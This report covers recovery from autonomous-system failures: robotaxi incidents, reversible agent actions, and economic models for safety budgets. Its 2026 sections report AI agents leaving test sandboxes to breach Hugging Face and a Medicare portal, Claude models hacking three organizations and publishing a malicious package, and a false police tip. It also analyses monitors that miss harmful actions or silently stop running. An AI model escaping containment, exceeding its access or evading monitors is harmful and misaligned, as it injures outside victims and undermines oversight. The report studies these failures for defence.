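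In an analysis that Cruise included in its filing, the engineering firm Exponent traced that second movement to two errors. The software had the pedestrian's position wrong and classified the impact as a side collision, for which the programmed response was to pull over. A correct reading would have produced an emergency stop. The car was also already in the outermost lane, with no room to pull over further, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place. The software never identified a person underneath, and the car stopped only because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which triggered one of the degraded states.

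Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving by then. Koopman argues that it should have stayed still until they had looked. He suspects that its designers were reacting to public criticism of earlier Cruise cars that had become stranded in traffic. He is guessing at their motives, but the trade-off is real, since clearing the road quickly leaves less time to find out what the car hit.

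It's less clear whether a better car would have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, just as she landed in the lane, would have prevented it, but that a reasonable human driver probably could not have reacted in time. The dragging is an easier case, because Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. Koopman also notes that Exponent found no hardware or software failure. The car carried out the wrong response as programmed, so stricter limits on failure rates would not have helped.

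Accounts differ on how much the dragging added to her injuries. Koopman calls the increase severe, while Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) says the response "could increase risk of injury". The recall covered 950 copies of the driverless software. Cruise's remedy was to update the collision-detection software, and the company said an updated car would have stayed where it was on October 2.

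That update was ready within about five weeks, but Cruise handled the rest of the recovery much worse. A bystander called 911, and Koopman found no sign that anybody working for Cruise did. Staff abandoned the company's written plan for serious incidents because, according to one of them, it was "too manually intensive". Cruise kept its driverless cars running while it spent three weeks checking whether the fault could recur. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits on October 24, and Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet two days later.

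The department accused Cruise of not disclosing the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and General Motors hired to investigate, found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead regulators, but it blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards them. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) listed the consequences for Cruise: its chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs, and the company canceled its expansion and laid off 24% of its employees. Cruise had ceased operating by January 2025, when NHTSA closed the federal investigation (*ODI Resume*, 2025). Koopman thinks the poor disclosure did more than the collision to shut the service down.

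### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Two years later, Waymo's cars had the opposite problem and stayed still when they should have moved. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests piled up and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

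The county's transportation authority (SFCTA) probably counted stops rather than cars when it reported in *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Waymo (2026) told the CPUC that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Some of those stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The car eventually drove on by itself in more than 96% of the 1,593 stops. The remainder fits the authority's count of at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve by hand.

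Waymo lost an evening's business and resumed service the next day in most areas. Other people suffered more serious consequences. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Nobody has published a credible figure for the total cost in dollars.

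Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The timeline supports him. Some signals were dark by noon and requests far exceeded their usual volume at about 5 p.m., but Waymo did not suspend the service until about 5:55 p.m. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is hard for remote staff who handle each car separately.

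Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark signals. It can now also mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. It told the city's supervisors that it had increased training for its emergency-hotline staff and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first. In May 2026, after the regulator's staff asked for more information, Waymo also submitted procedures for rider safety during disruptions (CPUC, 2026).

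After the Cruise collision, Koopman advised that cars wait for a human operator before moving, but cars waiting for operators later blocked traffic in San Francisco. The advice still seems right for collisions, which are rare enough that an operator can answer within seconds if those calls don't queue behind routine questions about traffic lights. At an intersection where the traffic lights are out, a long wait is itself a hazard, so the car needs a way to cross or get out of the road without help.

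### What physical safety measures cost

There are no reliable public figures for what safety equipment and certification add to the price of a robot cell, or for what remote staff add to the cost of a vehicle fleet. Fences and switches have list prices, but the full cost also includes engineering time, floor space and slower running, which depend on the layout. A factory can find out the cost for its own layout by asking for two quotations for the same job, one with a fence and one with a slower arm that can work without one.

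Robotaxi companies do not disclose their staffing numbers. SFCTA reports that at a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote operators to vehicles or say when it would add capacity. Some invented numbers show why the ratio matters. Suppose 800 cars each send one request an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. About seven operators would be busy at any moment, so ten on duty could handle the requests. Filling one post around the clock takes about five employees, so ten posts would need 50. At $60,000 each, they would cost $3 million a year, or $3,750 per car.

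Now suppose a power cut makes each car send a request after every three minutes of driving. Ten people can answer 20 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer only once in 40 minutes and stands still for about 37 of them. Keeping up would take about 115 people on duty, and staffing at that level all year would cost about $43,000 per car.

On these assumptions, rather than staff permanently for a blackout, an operator would do better to reduce the number of requests, as Waymo has, keep extra staff on call, and take cars off the road as soon as a surge begins. Reducing requests is safe only if the software handles dark intersections well without help. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging but don't prove that it does, since remote staff presumably approved some of them.

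### Specialized robots, required security and bans

Vermeer and colleagues worry more about somebody taking control of large numbers of robots than about collisions and stalls, which come from machines that malfunction or misjudge a situation. They consider a future with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. An attacker using AGI, or a rogue AGI itself, might exploit a flaw that many robots share. In the worst case, the robots move freely, have dexterous hands and carry enough computing power to run AGI. Such robots could attack fuel depots or block roads, and repair workers might be scarce because robots had replaced them.

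Vermeer and colleagues would start by favoring specialized robots, because a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do far less harm than a hacked humanoid. They borrow a rule from cybersecurity that a machine should have only the features its job needs, and that its designers should have to justify any others. Like rerouting the conveyor, this removes a hazard instead of guarding against it. For example, a robot that never lifts anything doesn't need arms, and one that follows a fixed route may not need a powerful processor.

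For security, regulators could also require robots to accept wireless commands only from authorized controllers over an encrypted channel, and software updates only through a cable at an approved charging station. The cable rule would make a mass hijacking harder and keep updates from going wrong while a robot is working. But it would also delay urgent fixes, since a robot stranded in the street could not receive one until somebody brought it back to a station.

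Vermeer and colleagues reserve outright bans for the most dangerous combinations. They would forbid the sale of armed, generally capable robots with AGI for any civilian use. Unarmed robots that combine movement, dexterity and onboard AGI might face bans only in some sensitive places. They would keep even simple robots out of military command centers.

The main objection to restricting what robots can do is that it could harm competitiveness. The abilities that make a robot dangerous in an attacker's hands also make it useful to its owner, so a country that restricts them gives up some of the work robots could do. Its manufacturers may also fall behind foreign rivals. Vermeer and colleagues largely concede this, writing that few, if any, comprehensive restrictions would avoid putting competitiveness at risk. They also warn that Chinese dominance of robotics would threaten US security, so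 a rule that weakened American manufacturers could increase the danger it was meant to reduce. Applying the same rule to imports would protect those manufacturers at home but not in export markets.

A ban would also be hard to enforce. Malicious builders would ignore it, lawful ones might follow its wording but defeat its purpose, and inspectors could not easily check millions of robots.

These objections are strong against broad bans, but much weaker against leaving out an arm or a processor that the job doesn't require, which may even make the robot cheaper. Vermeer and colleagues estimate neither the probability of a mass hijacking nor the cost of preventing one, so we can't tell from their scenarios how much useful work a country should give up. The case for basic security doesn't depend on those scenarios, because criminals can already hack a poorly protected robot without AGI.

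## Choosing counter-measures for AI agents and frontier models

Stopping a software agent doesn't reverse what it has already done, so most of the work of making its mistakes repairable comes before it starts. Somebody has to decide what the agent may access, back up whatever it might change, and identify which of its actions nobody could undo.

*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper, distinguishes an agent's context (the information it is working from) from its effects on the outside world. Engineers can always roll back the context by deleting the latest part, but they can reverse only some of the outside effects. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) likewise points out that correcting an agent's information does not undo the changes the agent has already made.

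*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for reversing an outside effect exactly. There must be a full record of the earlier state. The person or program making the repair must already have the authority to restore that state without help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. The PocketOS deletion failed the second condition, because only Railway could restore the data.

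### Changing a live database

Suppose a car-rental company asks an agent to merge duplicate customer records in its live database, delete the leftovers, and email the affected customers. The company could add six counter-measures, one after another.

| Counter-measure | What the company gains | What it still can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions: the agent can edit customer records but can't delete the database or touch payments | The agent can't wipe everything with one command | Overwritten customer records, since the task requires that access |
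| Isolated test environment: the agent first works on a copy filled with invented customers | Mistakes that show up in the test do no harm | Mistakes that appear only with real records |
| Backup under a separate account that the agent can't reach | Staff can restore any record that existed when they made the backup | The loss of bookings made since the backup |
| Staged changes: 100 records first, then the rest, with duplicates hidden for 30 days before deletion | Staff can bring back a hidden record at any time in those 30 days | The final deletion, once the backups expire |
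| Log of the old and new contents of every record | Staff can reverse one bad merge and leave later bookings alone | What people did because of the bad merge, such as giving a car to the wrong customer |
| Human approval before the final deletion and the emails | A person can refuse | An email that has gone out |

Approval doesn't make anything reversible, so it is best kept for the actions that the other five counter-measures can't repair.

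Waghmare and Sufi tested how restoring a backup can destroy later work, using text files that a colleague had edited after the agent did. Restoring the whole file from a saved copy erased the colleague's edit. A merging program kept that edit when the two changes were in separate paragraphs, and stopped when they overlapped. In a small database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody else had since added. The database then matched its state before the agent started, so a company that checked its recovery by comparing those two states would have missed the loss.

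Waghmare and Sufi made 48 such observations on files and 32 on databases and Git, a program that tracks versions of software. They used small invented examples on their own machines, and nobody else was changing the data while a rollback ran. Their results are a good guide to what can go wrong in a recovery, but not to how often that happens.

### Research systems with a built-in undo

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory and other state over long periods, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. Ways of reversing outside effects, such as payments and deletions, were even rarer.

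*POLAR* (2026) describes STRATUS, a system that tries to make an agent's failures recoverable. STRATUS groups the agent's changes into limited batches and saves the state of the system before each one. A separate undo agent keeps a list of the actions taken. STRATUS scores the severity of the problem to decide whether to keep the batch or have the undo agent reverse it. SagaLLM, which *POLAR* also describes, prepares a compensating action for each step while it plans the work, as a shop might prepare a refund for each payment. After a failure, it runs those actions in reverse order.

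*AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together, but keeps a memory of the failed attempt so that the agent can try something else. According to *POLAR*, systems like STRATUS and SagaLLM let people audit a rollback only after it has run. *POLAR* instead works out the recovery steps before the action, so whoever approves the action can inspect them first.

Waghmare and Sufi's system, Reversibility Classes, sorts each proposed action into one of five classes, from actions that change nothing to actions that nobody can reverse. It doesn't undo actions itself. By default, a person must approve any action in the three least reversible classes before it goes ahead. An action can move to a safer class if the company first confirms that it has saved the earlier state. In draft ratings of 536 tools that agents can use, such as commands for editing files or sending messages,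 Waghmare and Sufi classed 333 as read-only and 115 as irreversible, more than half of the 203 tools that change anything. The drafts may be too lenient. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI model's help, only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the drafts, and 67 were stricter.

The two researchers then replayed 2,158 recorded runs by agents using an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In some runs, the test's designers had planted hostile instructions in the material the agent would read. In 29 of these, the attack succeeded and the researchers could tie it to one action. Their system would have asked a person for approval before that action in all 29 runs, while a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes would have asked in 18. The system would have asked in the other 11 only because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak. In 1,209 ordinary runs, it would have asked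 for approval 1,904 times, nine more than the simpler rule. No people took part in the replay, so it can't show whether anyone would have refused.

That is about 1.6 requests per ordinary task, which may be more than people will read with care. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's figures on its coding agent, Claude Code. New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users, so they may have switched from checking each step to watching for trouble. Watching is a sensible way to supervise work that people can reverse, but it would have been too slow to save PocketOS's database.

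Reading everything afterwards isn't practical either. In a study of Anthropic's staff, reported by Inc. Russia in October 2026, even a nontechnical employee would have needed half the working day to read what their agents produced. The company in the database example could reasonably let the merges run and ask its manager two questions, one about the final deletion and one about the emails.

### Withdrawing a hosted model and recalling an open one

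Sometimes the fault is in the model rather than in one agent's use of it. A developer might discover after release that its model gives useful help to people planning attacks. Whether the developer can then withdraw the model depends on who has its weights, the numbers adjusted in training and needed to run it.

A hosted model's weights stay on the developer's servers, and customers send requests to them. The developer can block a customer, go back to an earlier version, or stop answering requests altogether. Anybody can download the weights of an open-weight model. Its developer can take down the download page and publish a corrected version, but it can't delete the copies on other people's machines or make their owners install the correction. Cruise, by contrast, could update every one of its cars. Waghmare and Sufi class any disclosure to outsiders as irreversible, whatever backups exist,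 and releasing weights is a disclosure.

Finding every copy of a model can take days, even inside one company. In July 2026, OpenAI traced an attack on another company to agents running mainly on an internal research model that it had never planned to release. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, staff reported by July 23 that they had shut down all work involving that family of models. They then found one more copy, which they shut down on July 29, nine days after tracing the attack.

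Withdrawing a hosted model can itself cause a correlated failure if thousands of businesses, or every office of a benefits agency, depend on it.

The permanence of open weights can also help people recover, because no supplier can withdraw the model during an emergency. After the July attack, its victim, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, first tried to analyze the attackers' activity with hosted models. Their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of malicious commands. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, so the analysis also didn't send the stolen passwords and keys outside the company. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises others to have such a model vetted and ready before they need one.

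Before releasing an open-weight model, a developer therefore has to finish the checks that could still be done after release if the model were hosted. The developer could first host the model for a few months to see how it fails, then publish the weights. That trial would miss some dangers, because people who have the weights can retrain the model to behave differently.

### How long detection and repair took in 2026

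Three cases in 2026 are dated precisely enough to measure the response. In each, a developer was running models without the safeguards it puts on its public products. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. Another OpenAI agent, assigned to research medical spending, opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of three organizations during security exercises that should have had no internet access.

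| Case | Began | Detected | Contained | Disclosed | From start to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11 | By July 16 (Hugging Face); traced July 20 (OpenAI) | By July 16 at Hugging Face; July 20 to 29 at OpenAI | July 16 (Hugging Face); July 21 (OpenAI) | Up to 5 days for Hugging Face; 9 for OpenAI |
| Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 (OpenAI) | September 15, when the portal went offline | September 10 to the agency; September 24 to the public | Up to 54 days |
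| Three organizations reached by Claude | April, for the earliest | July 23 to 24 | July 23, when Anthropic stopped its cyber tests | July 27 to those it could reach; July 30 to the public | At least 12 weeks for the earliest |

(The Medicare dates are in Australian time.)

Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems within days. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company had contained the attack and gone to the police before it knew who was responsible. It rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, but it could not repair everything. OpenAI reports that the agents downloaded four private collections of code and copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. Lampson thought this kind of loss of confidentiality might be impossible to reverse.

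OpenAI had two earlier chances to stop its agents. On June 27, staff followed an alert to unexpected activity in the testing environment, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5, staff followed another alert to a serious compromise of an internal service. They took the service offline that day, made fixes, and resumed cyber tests on July 7. Agents were on the public internet the next day. The alarms worked both times, but the people who answered them misjudged what they found. OpenAI admits that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

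CyberScoop reports that OpenAI staff will now get an alert within 30 minutes of a problem, and that work will pause automatically if the problem isn't resolved. The automatic pause looks like the more valuable change, provided that nobody can mark an alert as resolved as easily as staff dismissed the one on June 27. Outsiders know less about that dismissal than about the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to review only the events of July 7 to 13, which leaves out both alerts.

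The Medicare case took far longer. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to June 18 and the notice to September 10. The first is a US date and the second an Australian one, so the gap was 83 days. OpenAI found the breach only when it looked back through billions of training and test runs. It said it had no evidence of access to patient records. The government's systems had also missed the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Albanese as saying that the investigation would examine why.

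Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two organizations the company managed to reach had noticed nothing either. The case also shows that even a fast response can come too late. One model published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of code. PyPI's automatic checks removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it.

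The table can only include cases that somebody eventually found, so its average delay is probably shorter than the true average.

### What Anthropic's monitoring figures leave out

If investigators need weeks to find a breach in old records, a developer has good reason to check agents' actions before they run. On Anthropic's main internal platform, where about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August 2026, one monitor screens every action beforehand. According to Business Today, a second system reviews the agents' activity afterwards and flags one or two transcripts per thousand. About 50 urgent cases a week go to people.

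Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives the blocking rate as about one in 47,000, out of more than a billion decisions that month. That is roughly 21,000 blocked actions, or nearly 700 a day. A small team can properly read seven urgent cases a day, whereas most companies couldn't review every change that carefully if a person had to approve each one.

The blocking rate doesn't show how many harmful actions got through. Suppose all 21,000 blocked actions were harmful. If the monitor catches 99% of harmful actions, it missed about 200 that month. If it catches 90%, it missed about 2,400, and if it catches half, it missed another 21,000. Anthropic would have published the same rate, one in 47,000, in all three cases. Some of the blocked actions were presumably harmless, and frequent false alarms would teach staff to ignore the monitor. The count of 50 urgent cases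 also doesn't show how quickly people dealt with them, or whether the damage had already happened.

A low number of blocks can also mean that a monitor isn't running. *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026) relays Anthropic's account of a different safeguard, a program that should have intercepted requests posing a biological risk. Because of a faulty setting, it never ran from May 2025 to April 2026 on a channel that collected feedback from contractors, which involved about 50,000 people and 133 million conversations. The setting also switched off the logs, so nothing reached a human reviewer, and for a year Anthropic had no way of knowing whether contractors were misusing the channel. Anthropic later scanned the stored conversations with another model, checked 62 flagged ones by hand, and found no misuse that had given an attacker practical help.

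A developer can estimate how often its monitor misses harmful actions by planting known examples among an agent's real actions and counting how many the monitor blocks. The developer would also learn within a day if the monitor had stopped running. The estimate would be too optimistic if real failures look different from the planted ones.

### Incident reports, emergency contacts and rehearsals

Victims, other developers and governments can do little about an incident until somebody tells them. The best evidence that reporting helps is what happened in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack on July 21. In response, Anthropic began searching its own records two days later, and by July 24 it had gone through 141,006 test runs and found all three of its incidents, the earliest from April. Meta also said in the following weeks that its models had hacked real systems during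 testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). This isn't proof, because Anthropic might have found its incidents anyway, though it had not done so in the previous three months.

Reporting has since become more regular. Soni writes that OpenAI promised in September to publish reports on unexpected or unauthorized behavior by its models, and released six at once. In October Anthropic disclosed further incidents, which it considered less serious. In one, a model sent the police a false tip about a murder, and in another, agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that the US administration then told AI companies to notify the people affected by such incidents and fix the damage.

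A public report may point other attackers to a weakness the victim hasn't yet fixed. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, wanted OpenAI to publish nothing about the portal without its agreement. On July 27, Anthropic told the organizations it could reach, and three days later it went public without naming them. Telling victims privately before publishing seems sensible, as long as the notice goes out quickly and to the right person.

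OpenAI's notice to Australia did neither. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages that the government later released. OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on September 10, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff first read it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. On September 15, after a weekend, they confirmed the weakness, rated the incident as "low" impact, and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office heard about it on September 19, and within days the prime minister called the situation unacceptable.

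An emergency contact with the authority to shut down the portal might have saved most of the five and a half days between the email and the shutdown. But OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it, which accounts for 83 of the 88 days the weakness was open. A deadline for telling victims would have saved more time than an emergency contact, though a government can set up the contact without anyone else's cooperation.

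The evidence for rehearsals is thinner. It shows weaknesses that a rehearsal would probably have exposed, but no recoveries that a rehearsal made faster. A test message sent to Services Australia at night would have shown that nobody read the inbox until the next daily check. Hugging Face would have learned from a rehearsal, before the attack, that hosted models refuse to analyze malicious code. The intruders spread through its systems over a weekend, and the company has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day. An organization can test such an arrangement by triggering a false alarm early on a Sunday and timing how long the alert takes to reach somebody who is allowed to switch the system off.

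## Setting the size of the safety budget

An emergency contact costs almost nothing, but reviewers, spare machines and research staff are expensive, so an organization has to decide how much to spend on them. Economists' basic rule is to keep spending until the last dollar prevents just one dollar of expected loss, which is the chance of a loss multiplied by its size.

Suppose a company has a 10% chance of losing $1 million this year, so its expected loss is $100,000. A $30,000 control that halves the chance cuts the expected loss by $50,000 and is worth buying. A second $30,000 control that halves the chance again cuts it by only $25,000, so the company should stop at one. A company that checked only the totals would miss this, because the two controls together cost $60,000 and save $75,000.

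The same rule can settle how many of an AI agent's actions people should review. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, assign a fixed cost to each review and an expected harm to each unreviewed action. That harm grows as people review fewer of the agent's other actions, because one mistake feeds into the next. In their example, an unreviewed action does 2.5 times as much harm when people review nothing as when they review nearly everything. If a review costs $1 and an unreviewed action does 30 cents of harm when people review nearly everything, they should review about 22% of actions. If that harm is 80 cents, they should review about 92%, and if it is above $1, they should review everything. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how quickly an agent's mistakes spread in a real company.

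### Splitting one budget between prevention and recovery

In a 1972 paper on insurance, the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished spending that makes a loss less likely (self-protection) from spending that makes it smaller (self-insurance). Self-protection is prevention, and self-insurance covers mitigation and recovery.

The warehouse with sixty pallet robots can buy some of each. It can test software updates on a few spare robots, which makes a fleet-wide halt less likely, or keep forklifts and licensed drivers, which makes a halt cheaper. Here are some invented figures for one year:

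| Amount spent on one measure | Chance of a halt, if spent on testing | Cost of a halt, if spent on forklifts and drivers |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 40% | $1,000,000 |
| $20,000 | 28% | $700,000 |
| $40,000 | 20% | $500,000 |
| $60,000 | 15% | $380,000 |
| $80,000 | 12% | $310,000 |

If the owner has $80,000 and spends it all on testing, the expected loss is 12% of $1 million, or $120,000. If it all goes on forklifts and drivers, the expected loss is $124,000. An even split gives 20% of $500,000, or $100,000, which is the lowest expected loss the owner can get with that sum.

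The owner can also use the marginal rule to check whether $80,000 is the right total. Another $20,000 of testing would cut the expected loss from $100,000 to $75,000, so it's worth buying. After that, another $20,000 on either measure would save at most $18,000, so the owner should stop at $100,000, with $60,000 for testing and $40,000 for forklifts and drivers.

Prevention and recovery each make the other less valuable. With no testing, the first $20,000 spent on forklifts and drivers saves $120,000 a year, but with $60,000 of testing it saves only $45,000. If separate teams plan prevention and recovery, and each assumes the other will do nothing, they will probably spend too much between them.

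Expected loss also doesn't show how bad the worst year can get. If the warehouse has $600,000 in reserve, spending the whole $80,000 on testing leaves a 12% chance each year of a loss that bankrupts it. The even split makes a halt more likely, but the halt costs $500,000, which the reserve can cover. An owner who needs failures to stay recoverable should first make sure the reserve can cover them, and only then minimize expected loss.

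### The 37% ceiling

Gordon and Loeb (2002) concluded in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* that a firm should generally spend only a small fraction of the expected loss from a security breach on preventing it. Under their assumptions about how spending lowers the chance of a breach, the best amount is never more than about 37% of the expected loss.

One type of protection they considered shows where the figure comes from. Let E be the expected loss with no protection, and suppose each extra dollar removes the same small fraction, k, of the remaining risk. A firm that spends z then has a total cost of z + E × e^(−kz), its spending plus the remaining expected loss. The total is lowest when z = ln(kE)/k. As a share of E, that is ln(kE)/(kE), which peaks at 1/e, or 36.8%, when kE equals e (about 2.718).

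For an expected loss of $100 million, the best spending depends on how much it costs to halve the remaining risk:

| Cost of each halving | Best spending | Expected loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $19.0 million | $7.2 million | $26.2 million |
| $10 million | $27.9 million | $14.4 million | $42.4 million |
| $25.5 million | $36.8 million | $36.8 million | $73.6 million |
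| $50 million | $23.6 million | $72.1 million | $95.7 million |
| $80 million | $0 | $100 million | $100 million |

The 37% is a ceiling, and a firm that spent that much would usually spend too much. Spending is highest in the middle of the table because the firm soon has enough protection when it is cheap, and does better to accept the risk when protection is very expensive. This is why Gordon and Loeb advise against automatically spending the most on whatever is most vulnerable.

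The ceiling depends on the firm being able to buy protection in small increments, each reducing the expected loss by less than the one before. If a single $90 million control would remove the whole $100 million expected loss, and anything cheaper would achieve nothing, the firm should spend the $90 million. Some safety measures are all-or-nothing in this way. For example, a partly built containment system may provide no protection.

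The ceiling can also mislead when a loss would ruin the firm. Suppose the $100 million expected loss comes from a 10% chance of losing $1 billion. A family whose entire fortune is a $1.05 billion company would have $50 million left after such a loss. If they regard every halving of their wealth as equally bad, they should be willing to pay up to $276 million to remove the risk, far more than the expected loss. Shareholders of a company worth only $300 million have an incentive to spend less, because they can lose at most $300 million. Their expected loss is $30 million and their ceiling is $11 million, though the danger is the same size.

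Losses to outsiders cause a similar problem. Farrow (2016), in *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model*, describes the loss in the model as the loss to the firm. If a breach has an expected cost of $100 million for the firm and another $300 million for its customers, the relevant total is $400 million. If each $25.5 million of spending halves the expected loss, the firm minimizes its own costs by spending $36.8 million, but minimizing everyone's combined costs takes $87.8 million. The firm spends less because it bears only a quarter of the loss, not because it has made a mistake.

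Darapaneni and colleagues apply the ceiling to controls on AI agents and describe any program that spends more as "over-insuring". The ceiling seems fine for a purchasing agent that might overpay its owner's suppliers. For an agent that could expose thousands of medical records, it would be reasonable only if the expected loss included harm to the patients.

### How much defense each unit of AI needs

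Gordon and Loeb take the danger as given. But companies choose how much AI to deploy, and each added agent or connection gives attackers another way in. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) includes that choice in a model of one firm defending itself against cyberattacks.

In the model, λ (lambda) is how severe the loss is once an attacker gets in, and θ (theta) is how capable the AI is. A firm can lower λ by keeping its data in separate compartments and limiting access to them. Choi assumes that firms give more capable AI wider access, so a breach causes λθ of damage per unit of AI deployed.

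Let α be the amount of AI deployed and d the amount of defense. The chance that an attack succeeds is α/(α + d), and the damage is λθα, so the expected loss is λθα²/(α + d). One more unit of defense costs 1 and lowers the expected loss by λθα²/(α + d)². Under the marginal rule these are equal, which gives α + d = α√(λθ), so the firm buys √(λθ) − 1 units of defense for each unit of AI. If λθ is 1 or less, defense never repays its cost and the firm buys none.

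| λθ | Defense per unit of AI | Chance an attack succeeds | Expected loss per unit with no defense | Defense plus remaining loss, per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 2.25 | 0.5 | 67% | 2.25 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 50% | 4 | 3 |

(The 100% means that the extra exposure created by the AI is undefended. The firm's ordinary security stays in place.)

This makes the matching argument precise, at least for one kind of harm. If λθ stays the same, a firm that doubles its deployment should double its defense. If the AI is also becoming more capable, defense has to grow faster than deployment. The formula is also consistent with the 37% ceiling, since defense peaks at 25% of the undefended loss, when λθ is 4.

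Limiting access can be better than buying more defense. Choi gives each firm a readiness score, μ (mu), for how well its organization can use AI. When λθ is above 1, the most profitable deployment is θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ). A firm where θ, μ and λ are all 2 deploys 1 unit of AI and buys 1 unit of defense. If tighter access limits cut λ to 1.125, the firm deploys 2 units of AI and needs only half a unit of defense for each, so the same defense budget protects twice as much AI. This comparison leaves out the cost of the access limits.

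The model also implies that the best amount of AI to deploy can fall as AI improves. With λ and μ both at 2, raising θ from 1 to 2 lowers the best deployment from 1.17 units to 1, because the added danger outweighs the added productivity.

A manager can't enter dollar amounts directly into the formula because deployment and defense are index numbers, and there is no agreed way to measure λθ for a real firm. The link between capability and access is also an assumption. Choi cites a 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74% of organizations gave agents more privileges than they needed, but acknowledges that such surveys don't show that more capable systems get more access. Like the 37% ceiling, the basic formula counts only the firm's own losses and leaves out losses to outsiders.

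### What a whole society should pay

A company's own losses are no guide to a failure that could kill everyone. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) estimates how much it would be worth spending to make human extinction from AI less likely. The main calculation counts only the lives of people alive today.

Jones first compares the risk from AI with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease that would kill about 0.3% of people. Many experts put the risk from AI at least that high. Jones doesn't rely heavily on this comparison, and he says there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

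His model needs five numbers:

1. **The value of a life.** US agencies use about $10 million for an average American, or roughly 180 years of average consumption at $56,000 a year. The danger arrives in ten years, when somebody who now has 40 years left will have 30, so Jones cuts the value to $7.5 million. Discounting for the delay leaves about 122 years of consumption.
2. **The risk with no mitigation.** He assumes a single 1% chance of extinction.
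3. **The share of the risk that money can remove.** He assumes half, so no amount of spending gets the risk below 0.5%.
4. **The effectiveness of spending.** He assumes that one full year of GDP would remove half of the removable part.
5. **The length of the dangerous period.** He assumes ten years, with the same share of GDP spent in each.

Spending 10% of GDP for ten years equals one year of GDP, so it would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Jones looks for the share of GDP, s, at which the last dollar is just worth spending. With his numbers, the condition is e^(6.93s) = 4.23 × (1 − s)². The 6.93 is ten years multiplied by the natural logarithm of 2, which comes from halving the removable risk. The 4.23 is 6.93 × 0.005 × 122, which combines effectiveness, removable risk and the value of a life. The squared term appears because people miss each dollar more as they give up more of their income.

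| Share of GDP spent each year | Risk that remains | Benefit of the last dollar | What that dollar is worth to the people paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00% | $4.23 | $1.00 |
| 5% | 0.85% | $2.99 | $1.11 |
| 10% | 0.75% | $2.12 | $1.23 |
| 15.8% | 0.67% | $1.41 | $1.41 |
| 20% | 0.63% | $1.06 | $1.56 |

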